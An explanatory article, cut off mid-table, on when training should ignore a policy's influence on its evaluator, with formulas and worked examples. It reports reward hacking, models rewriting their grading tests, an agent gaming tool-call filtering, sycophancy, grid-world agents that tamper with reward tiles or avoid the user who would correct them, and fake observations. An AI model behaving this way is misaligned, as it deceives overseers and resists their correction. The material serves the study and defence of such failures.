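# When ignoring a system's influence on its evaluator is safe and when it is harmful

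## How a system can change what judges it

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The system being trained is called the *policy*. It maps an input, such as a user's question or the view from a robot's camera, to an output or an action. The *evaluator* produces the scores. It can be a short program that counts passed tests, a person who marks answers, or a second machine-learning model that imitates such a person.

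Standard algorithms rest on the assumption that the policy cannot alter its evaluator, much as a chess program cannot alter the rules of chess. This assumption fits poorly when a system talks all day to the people who rate it, or runs on the same machine as its own tests. Researchers disagree about how training should handle such cases, and some of their recommendations are nearly opposite.

### Training an assistant on people's ratings

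*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. The model responds to a prompt, its responses are rated using several reward signals, and the model is updated to make higher-rated responses more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

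Training needs far more scores than users or hired raters can give, so developers usually train a model to predict the scores. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts from a *reference policy*, an assistant that has already learned from example answers. For each prompt $x$ the assistant writes two answers and a rater picks the better one. Picking is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, points out. Developers then use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer $y$ a number $r_\phi(x,y)$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$ is

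$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_0)\big)}.$$

If the two numbers are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If the number for $y_0$ is higher by 2, the rater picks $y_0$ about 88% of the time. The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Fitting the model means choosing $\phi$ so that these probabilities match the raters' actual choices.

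The policy has parameters of its own, $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the policy's objective as

$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

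The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model is a stand-in for the raters. If training pushes hard enough on the score, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare word fragments that a model repeats because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly.

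The penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike the ones that the raters compared, and the reward model's scores for them become less reliable. In *iterated RLHF*, a response to this problem, the latest policy writes new pairs of answers, raters compare them, developers retrain the reward model, and the policy trains against the new version. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, though a little remained at the end.

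In commercial systems, a round can take only hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding assistant, Composer, into reward signals and releases a newly trained version as often as every five hours.

### Three routes from the policy to its evaluator

In practice, the policy's behaviour can change $\phi$, or the people whose judgements $\phi$ summarises, even though $\theta$ and $\phi$ are written as separate parameters. *Influence* means any causal effect of the policy's outputs on the evaluator, whether or not training rewards that effect.

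Influencing an evaluator is narrower than getting an undeserved score from it. An assistant that flatters users who already like flattery has exploited its evaluator without changing it, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode describes only this. The assistant would be influencing its evaluator if users got used to the flattery and started marking down plain answers they would once have accepted.

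The most direct way for a system to change its evaluator is to alter the evaluator's code or stored parameters. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) cites a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable enough game-playing agent could use it to set its own score. The paper also analyses a toy grid world in which the agent's task is to carry diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. One tile stores the reward for each diamond and another stores the reward for each rock, and standing on either tile flips its value between −1 and +1. The best plan for a standard agent is to set both values to +1 and deliver both diamonds and rocks. Language models have done something similar. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave small models write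 access to the tests that graded their code, and during training the models learned to rewrite the tests.

A policy can also change the people who give the labels. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the replies. The assistant could learn to give better service, but it could also learn to make the user easier to please, for example by making them more willing to give high marks or by shifting their preferences towards ones that a simple rule can describe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this formally by giving a person's reward function a parameter that the AI's actions can shift. The same event can then get different scores under the person's original and changed reward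 functions, and it is no longer obvious which score should count.

Not all influence on people is bad; an assistant that shows a rater good evidence also influences the rater. *Tampering* is influence that breaks the link between the evaluator's scores and the intended task. Everitt and colleagues use the term for meddling with either the reward function's code or the feedback that trains the reward function.

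A system can also change its evaluator less visibly, by supplying the evaluator's training data, which requires neither broken software nor persuasion. In iterated RLHF, developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's answers, so the policy's habits determine what the raters compare. If an assistant almost stops giving short answers, the next batch of comparisons will contain hardly any. If the developers train only on that batch, the new reward model's scores for short answers will be little better than guesses. $\phi$ has then changed because $\theta$ did, even if every rater was careful and honest. Developers can't simply block this influence the way they can lock a file, because the purpose of the rounds is to retrain on the policy's own answers.

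### Influence and incentive

A system has an *incentive* to influence its evaluator when doing so would help its policy better satisfy the training objective. A system can influence its evaluator without such an incentive, or have the incentive and never exert the influence. Definitions vary slightly. Everitt and colleagues, who use the term "instrumental goal", also require that the system be able to cause the effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ask only whether the behaviour would improve performance, so a system may have an incentive that it never acts on.

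Their example is a content recommender whose score depends on predicting what users will click. Some users are harder to predict than others, and the recommender would score better if they left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. But learning which recommendations would do this may be too hard, in which case the recommender never acts on the incentive. The incentive still deserves attention because a more capable system might act on it. Uesato and colleagues give roughly this reason for studying incentives even where current systems do not tamper.

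Composer influenced its own evaluator without having an incentive to do so. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so escaped the bad score. The engineers responded by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer's outputs had led to this change in its evaluator, but the change lowered its reward, and nothing in the training could have favoured causing it.

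Influence can do harm even when it isn't rewarded. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) notes that an agent with no incentive to change some part of the world may still change it systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. How much this matters depends on what is affected. The paper calls a state "manipulable" if deliberately acting on it can easily cause harm, and "stable" if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable: it comes apart when pressed in the right spots, but it survives being used as a mallet. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable. Removing the incentive to influence a state makes an agent safe only if that state is stable, and the paper describes proving stability as an open challenge.

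### Three meanings of "ignoring"

The advice to train a policy as if it had no influence on its evaluator has three technically distinct forms, and papers use the terms for them inconsistently.

One way to ignore a system's influence on its evaluator is to hold the evaluator fixed when computing the update. The algorithm computes how $J(\theta,\phi)$ changes with $\theta$ while $\phi$ stays constant, then moves $\theta$ in a direction that increases $J$. The evaluator may well change afterwards, but the update ignores this. Ordinary RLHF works this way by default, and Gauthier and colleagues call it myopic. A *myopic update* raises the score from the present evaluator, while a *foresighted update* also accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the evaluator at the next retraining.

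An agent can treat its evaluator as fixed and still plan far ahead in every other respect. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to analyze agents that plan over many steps but score every imagined future with their current reward function.

In reinforcement learning, "myopic" can also mean optimising only the next step. An ordinary agent maximises a sum of present and future rewards, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents this way and have an overseer supply the foresight through *approval*, a judgement of how good an action is, given all its expected consequences. Such an agent gains nothing by acting at step one to corrupt its score at step five. It still gains by misleading the overseer about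 step one itself, as *MONA* acknowledges.

If a frozen reward model scores whole conversations and gives weight to the user's closing message, an assistant trained against it can learn to spend ten turns coaxing the user towards a warm goodbye, even though the reward model's parameters never change. Optimising each reply separately, using approval that the overseer gives without waiting to see how the conversation turns out, would remove the reward for that plan.

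The last form is *decoupled feedback*, in which the policy samples the judged action independently of the action it takes. In Uesato and colleagues' version, the policy draws two actions at each step. It carries out one and the supervisor judges the other, and the resulting score makes only the judged action more or less likely in future. Suppose the action carried out is to press a button that adds 10 to every score. The bonus goes to the other action, whatever it is, so on average pressing the button earns no more credit than anything else. The argument works only if the corruption raises all scores equally, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do not. Their method also optimises one step at a time, so it combines two of the meanings.

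### The question in dispute

Training can leave the effect of $\theta$ on $\phi$ out of the objective, so that the policy gains nothing by tampering. Gauthier and colleagues argue that training should count this effect, because myopic updates can end in *alignment collapse*, where the policy and reward model settle together far from what people want. Another option is to reduce the effect itself by keeping the code, the raters and the training data as far as possible out of the policy's reach.

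## The case for ignoring: cutting the causal path to the evaluator

Developers can protect an evaluator with passwords, encryption or a separate machine. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such barriers to hold indefinitely, because a capable enough system may find ways around most of them. They would rather change what the system optimises. If tampering never improves a plan's score, a strong system has no more reason to tamper than a weak one, and the designers don't have to keep outsmarting it. This is the main advantage of training a system as if it had no influence on its evaluator. The evidence for this approach is mostly proofs about diagrams, plus a few toy environments.

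### Reading incentives off a diagram

The proofs use *causal influence diagrams*, which are drawings of a decision problem. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that recommends a calorie intake to make its user fitter. The recommendation is a *decision node*, usually drawn as a square. The user's fitness, which the app tries to maximise, is a *utility node*, usually drawn as a diamond. The other variables, the user's activity and the step count on their fitness tracker, are *chance nodes*. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, so they run from activity to both the step count and fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness. A dotted arrow, or *information link*, runs from the step count to the recommendation because the app sees the step count before it decides. There is no information link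 from activity because the app cannot observe it.

The diagram shows only which variables can affect which. To get a full model, the designer adds probabilities for each chance and utility node given the nodes that point to it. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected total utility.

An event is an instrumental goal in Everitt and colleagues' sense only if the system can cause it and gains reward from it. Each condition corresponds to a chain of arrows on the diagram, so a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. No arrow leads from the calorie recommendation to the step count, so the app has no incentive to inflate it. But suppose the developers replace fitness with the user's satisfaction rating, and the app's advice also affects the standards by which the user rates it. A path now runs from the advice through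 the user's standards to the rating, so lowering those standards becomes a possible way to get a better rating.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, make this exact. An older definition counted any variable that an agent would gain from controlling, so a chess program had an incentive for its opponent's immediate resignation even with no way to bring it about. Their definition counts only what the agent's own decision $D$ can reach. There is a *control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some possible observation $\mathbf{pa}_D$ and some alternative decision $d$ satisfy

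$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}_D\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}_D\big].$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ behaved as though the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else responded to the agent's real choice. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, suggest picturing two copies of the decision, where one affects the world only through $X$ and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone changes the expected utility, the agent has an incentive to control $X$.

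Carey, Langlois and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive, meaning that at least one choice of probabilities produces it, if and only if the diagram contains a directed path $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to \mathcal{U}$. *Agent Incentives* (2021) also gives a criterion of this kind, under the name "instrumental control incentive".

The test can therefore show that the system gains nothing from controlling a variable, but it cannot prove that the system does gain. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but the actual dependence may be zero. If every user of the fitness app gave five stars whatever happened, the diagram would still include the path through their standards, but the app would gain nothing by lowering them. The test also requires an accurate diagram, because if the designers leave out an arrow that should be there, they may wrongly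 conclude that the system gains nothing from controlling a variable.

### Four agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to their grid world, where an agent should bring diamonds and not rocks to a goal area and can flip the stored reward for each by stepping on a tile. The grid also contains a user. When the agent walks over the user's tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start they are the wrong way round, so the agent's first reward function favours rocks. The reward at time $t$ is

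$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of the rewards it will actually receive. In the diagram, one path from its first action to the next reward runs through the state of the grid (the positions of the rocks and diamonds), and the designers want the agent to use this path. Another path runs through the stored parameters $\Theta$, so the agent can also raise its reward by setting both parameters to +1. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, this raises the reward from 0 to 2. The agent then has reason to stay away from the user, who would set the rock parameter back to −1.

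The remedy that Everitt and colleagues examine first goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent scores every imagined future with the reward function it has now. Its objective at time $t$ changes from

$$\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i;\Theta_i)\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i;\Theta_t),$$

where $S_i$ is the state at step $i$ and $m$ is the last step. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. Setting both parameters to +1 no longer makes an imagined pile of rocks and diamonds worth more, because the later parameters don't appear in the sum.

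If the parameters change at step two, the agent will act on the new ones from then on, and its behaviour may contradict its earlier plan. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then clear them out to make room for diamonds. The design doesn't specify whether the agent should take such changes into account when it plans, so the designer has to decide.

Suppose that it does. The agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks, and it predicts that crossing the user's tile would make it collect diamonds, which its present function scores at −1 each. So it avoids the user's tile and the parameter tiles, and delivers rocks. On the diagram, a path leads from the first action to the later parameters, then to the agent's later actions, and then through the state to the score that the present function assigns. This agent no longer rewrites its reward function to get an easy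 high score, but it has an incentive to keep the function as it is, mistakes included. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally behave this way.

The other variant plans as if its present reward function would determine all its later actions, ignoring that whatever reward function is in force later will determine them. The diagram of this agent's objective contains no path from the later parameters to the score, so the agent gains nothing by changing or protecting them. It sets off to fetch rocks. The user's tile lies directly between the starting tile and the rest of the grid, so the shortest route crosses it. The user corrects the parameters, and the agent replans with the new ones and delivers diamonds.

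| Agent | User's tile | Parameter tiles | Delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Avoids it once both parameters are +1 | Sets both to +1 | Diamonds and rocks |
| Current reward function, considering later changes | Walks around it | Keeps off them | Rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Crosses it on the way | Has no reason to visit them | Diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward from the user | Goes there as soon as possible | Has no use for them | Diamonds |

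The agent in the last row treats the user's correction as evidence about what the user intends, and it seeks out that evidence if it knows the user is trustworthy.

The ignoring agent succeeds partly because of the layout. It neither avoids the user nor looks for them, so if the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have kept delivering rocks. If its shortest route had crossed a parameter tile, it would have stepped on the tile and flipped the value, because it has no incentive to change the value or protect it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two variants depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it. If a system's first reward function is probably wrong, the user's ability to change it seems much more important.

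Ignoring is also easier to compute. The considering agent has to work backwards from the last step, finding the best action for every state and every possible reward function. The ignoring agent only needs to predict states. It compares policies under the current reward function, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function, because it values an action by assuming the best available action will follow. According to these analyses, some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally take those changes into account.

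A myopic update in RLHF has much the same structure as the ignoring agent. The policy still affects the next reward model, but that model has no effect on the score the policy is now maximising, so the causal path is cut only in the objective.

### What the guarantee rests on

Both variants depend on assumptions about missing arrows, and Everitt and colleagues remark that these would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

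Both variants require the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read the function's code and decide on that basis whether to cooperate with the agent, rewriting the function to make the agent look more cooperative could improve the outcome, even by the standards of the original function.

Both also need rewards to be *state-based*. The present reward function may score the future positions of rocks and diamonds but not the future contents of the parameter tiles. If it awarded a point for every later step at which the rock parameter was +1, an agent that judged the whole future by that function would still gain by setting the parameter to +1. A more realistic violation is a reward for high user ratings next month. The function that counts the ratings stays the same, but the ratings depend on what the users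 are like next month, so the agent can again gain by influencing the users who evaluate it.

The third assumption is that the reward function is *uninformative* about how the world works:

$$P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t,\Theta_{1:t})=P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t).$$

Without the third assumption, an agent that considers later changes might alter its reward function to learn something useful from the user's response. The ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never see its later reward functions and so could learn nothing from them. Under the first two assumptions alone, it has no instrumental goals regarding its reward function, whereas the considering agent can still have one under all three, which is to preserve that function.

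Everitt and colleagues admit that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions and recommend judging case by case. A reward model stored on a developer's server probably comes close to satisfying them, because it takes in an answer and returns a number, and almost nobody else reacts to its parameters. Everitt and colleagues prove their results for agents that learn while they act in the environment that produces their rewards. They expect many of the results to carry over when data collection and training are separate, but have not worked this out.

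The privacy assumption fits people much less well. A user whose tastes have changed gives different ratings, but also clicks on different things, asks for different things and talks to different friends. Those clicks, requests and conversations are part of the state, so the user's preferences affect the world directly. An assistant that scored every future by the user's current preferences could still gain by changing those preferences, if the change made the user do something that scores well under the current ones.

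### Letting a delicate variable take its natural course

Farquhar and colleagues allow for those extra arrows. They divide the state of the world into an ordinary part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$. A variable is delicate if it is manipulable and hard to specify a reward for. The reward can be hard to specify for different reasons. With a person's political views, it may be wrong to rank the possible values at all. With the stored reward function, a ranking exists but nobody can enforce it, because a modified function may no longer penalize the modification.

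Their *path-specific objective* credits an action with the reward it brings about through $S$, and gives it no credit for reward that arrives by way of $Z$. To calculate this, the designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out how $Z$ would have developed after it. The candidate action $a$ then gets the score

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

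up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of actions. On the left, $G'$ is the diagram without the arrows that lead into the delicate variables from actions and from the ordinary state. On the right is the total reward when the agent takes $a$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate variables take the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that they would have had after the default action. The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for all the random events, which are the same in both cases. No directed path leads from the action to $Z$ in $G'$, so an agent that is optimal for this objective has no incentive to control $Z$.

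Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent would have to barge them into a river. A standard agent does this and gets 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as though the person stayed on the path. It therefore gives the short path no value, even after barging, and takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the agent made a random move 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then benefited, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A designer who could specify the right penalty for barging, which Farquhar and colleagues set at −11, would score the standard agent at −1, the path-specific agent at 1 and its error-prone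 version at 0.9.

In this example, the penalty is easy to write and adding it would work just as well, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write it. The method also tolerates more opportunism than one might like. The agent will not push anyone into the river to get the ice cream, but it will take advantage if someone is already in it.

The designer must also specify how $Z$ would naturally have developed. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted default policy and record how $Z$ develops under it. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule of thumb for how $Z$ usually changes, or hold $Z$ at its present value, which is reasonable if it changes little. Holding $Z$ fixed reproduces current-reward-function optimisation, with the stored reward function as the delicate variable. It also covers a proposal in *Agent Incentives* to learn a model of a user's preferences,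 freeze it, and reward the agent according to the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues also fit decoupled approval into the scheme.

They show that experiments alone cannot generally measure these effects over more than one time step. The calculation combines a history in which the agent did $a$ with one in which it did $\bar a$, and only one of them actually happens. Unless the designer can run both in a simulator, the calculation needs further assumptions, and the estimate of $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ may be poor. The incentive to manipulate the user still disappears as long as the imputed values don't depend on the agent's action, even if they are inaccurate. A bad estimate does lower performance, because the agent plans for a user who differs from the real one.

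The other practical conditions that Farquhar and colleagues list are harder to avoid. Someone has to divide the world into variables and draw the arrows between them. They also have to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is difficult with beliefs, and decide which variables count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this last choice a complicated ethical decision.

### Bad rewards and false inputs

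Everitt and colleagues limit their conclusions to tampering and say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. If the user in the grid world had mistakenly asked for rocks, the ignoring agent would have delivered rocks. Overoptimisation does not require influence on the evaluator either, so removing the incentive for influence does nothing to prevent it.

Current-reward-function optimisation also leaves the evaluator's inputs unprotected. In another version of the grid world, the agent observes only four nearby tiles. Its reward function takes the same observations as input and bases the reward on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to these observations by stepping on a special tile. A standard agent's best plan is to fill its observations with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. Scoring the future with the present reward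 function instead of a later one makes no difference, because the function never changes. A coding assistant does something similar when it shows its rater a made-up test report.

For this problem, Everitt and colleagues use a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard, in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The agent has to predict what it will see later, and in this grid world it can clear the fake pictures away, so it has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. Its beliefs are then more accurate than its camera images. But the model that forms those beliefs may change over time, and the agent must ignore those later changes too, or it may acquire an incentive to preserve the model. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. This is hard for a large neural network, and Everitt and colleagues say only that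 the beliefs are interpretable in principle.

Another limit is that the analysis covers one decision at a time. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions to get good scores from a critic, which learns to predict the real reward. In a single-decision diagram, the actor has no incentive to control the state of the world, since only the critic's score counts for it. Yet it behaves as if it were trying to control the state and get more reward, because the critic keeps adjusting to the real reward. The single-decision test is reliable when no other part of the system adapts. In iterated RLHF the reward model does adapt, so a diagram of one policy update doesn't show how the policy and reward model will behave together over many rounds.

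All these results also describe an agent that maximises the objective in the diagram, which a trained network may not do.

### Influence without an incentive

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the term *impact incentive* for an agent's tendency to influence something, whether the influence serves the agent's utility or is a side effect. The path-specific objective removes only the part of this tendency that serves the utility.

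Farquhar and colleagues measured how much influence can remain. They used a simulated content recommender from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks picked articles, and each click earned a reward of 1. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. By design, users also grew more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks that made users' tastes more predictable.

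The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, because they held that a recommender may earn loyalty by serving people well but should not try to change their tastes. They then changed the selection score to count clicks as if preferences had followed their natural course. Averaged over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating that course slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the simulated default policy slowing it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

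But users' preferences kept drifting. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it repeatedly showed people their favourite topics. A rival method from Krueger and colleagues, which moves the recommenders between groups of users, looked good early on because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. In this environment, doing the job well changes the users, so no adjustment to the incentives can remove the effect. The experiment doesn't measure how much real users drift, because its designers built the drift into the simulation. It does show that removing an agent's incentive to influence people can leave much of its influence in place.

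Farquhar and colleagues' method removes a system's incentive to influence a variable, which prevents deliberate influence but not accidental influence. They contrast it with a confirmation box that makes a programmer type "Delete my_repo" before erasing a project, which guards against accidents but wouldn't stop a saboteur. The method therefore suits variables that are hard to change by accident. They suggest that a reward function's code may be one, since designers can isolate it. The method would fail to protect a recommender's users if their favourite content also happens to radicalise them. A reward model that developers retrain on the policy's own answers is more like those users than like isolated code, because ordinary answers can change it.

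## The case for decoupled feedback and short-horizon approval

An agent needs a reward function it can consult and a model of what will happen to score imagined futures with its present reward function. Many systems have neither. They act, receive a score and adjust, and the action may corrupt the score before it arrives. Decoupled feedback or short-horizon approval can still remove much or all of the gain from such corruption.

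### Learning from scores that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how much an agent can learn when some of its rewards are wrong. Their *corrupt reward decision process* has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but two reward functions. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ says how good state $s$ really is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent sees only the observed reward

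$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can distort the reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

An agent's *regret* is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent, however it learns, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so doing better in one means doing worse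 in the other. The robot, likewise, cannot tell whether the shower's rewards or the kitchen's are false.

Suppose that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even then, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, can settle permanently in a nearly worthless state. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, it can lose $1-1/n$ per step, almost the maximum. This can happen because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a state inflates its own reward, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-aggrandising".

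Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about the rewards of states other than the one it is in. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) or (1, 1), with one of the two observations false. With decoupled feedback, the agent can observe both rewards from each state. If it observes (0, 1) from both, it can be certain that those are the true rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt. More generally, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from some state known not to be corrupt, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, the majority of observations is always correct.

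A supervisor who evaluates situations while the robot is back in the laboratory could supply such reports. The argument assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report is about. This assumption fits a broken sensor well but a mistaken supervisor badly, because a person who wrongly thinks that showers are good for robots will say so wherever the robot is. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors need a different analysis.

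If no second opinion is available, they suggest that the agent optimise less hard by picking at random among all states with high observed reward, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. Under the same mild assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step.

### Judging an action the agent may not have taken

Uesato and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks. In each state, their agent gets feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes. They compare this with a design in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent carries it out. An action that tampers with the scores can't improve its own score, because that score has already been given, but the design is impractical because the supervisor has to approve every step.

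Decoupled approval offers similar protection without the wait. Here is one step of the version that uses policy gradients, a standard method for adjusting a policy's parameters $\theta$:

1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)$. Independently, it draws a query $k$ from the same policy.
3. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
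4. The supervisor gives $k$ an approval score $\delta(s,k)$. The agent receives a possibly corrupted version, $\tilde d$.
5. The agent adds $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ to its parameters, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. If the agent always used $k=a$, the procedure would be the ordinary algorithm for learning from approval.

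The main result assumes that corruption adds an offset $c_{s'}$ to the score. The offset may depend on the state that the action led to, but not on the query. Leaving out $\alpha$, the expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]
=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]
+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

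The last term is a product of two averages because $s'$ depends on $a$, and $k$ is independent of $a$. Its second factor is zero, since the probabilities of all queries always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

On average, then, the agent makes the same update as it would with accurate scores, however large the offset. This holds even if the supervisor does not notice the tampering. Without decoupling, the same action determines both the offset and the gradient, so the expectation of their product does not factor and the offset remains in the average update.

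Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The honest action deserves an approval of 1. The tampering action deserves 0, but it adds 10 to whatever score the policy receives. Suppose the policy currently picks each action half the time, and its only parameter, $\theta$, is the log-odds of tampering. Then $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for honesty.

Without decoupling, the honest action scores 1 and changes the parameter by −0.5, in units of $\alpha$. The tampering action scores 10 and changes it by +5. The average is +2.25, so training makes tampering more likely. With decoupling, four combinations are equally likely:

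| Action taken | Action judged | Score received | Change in parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |
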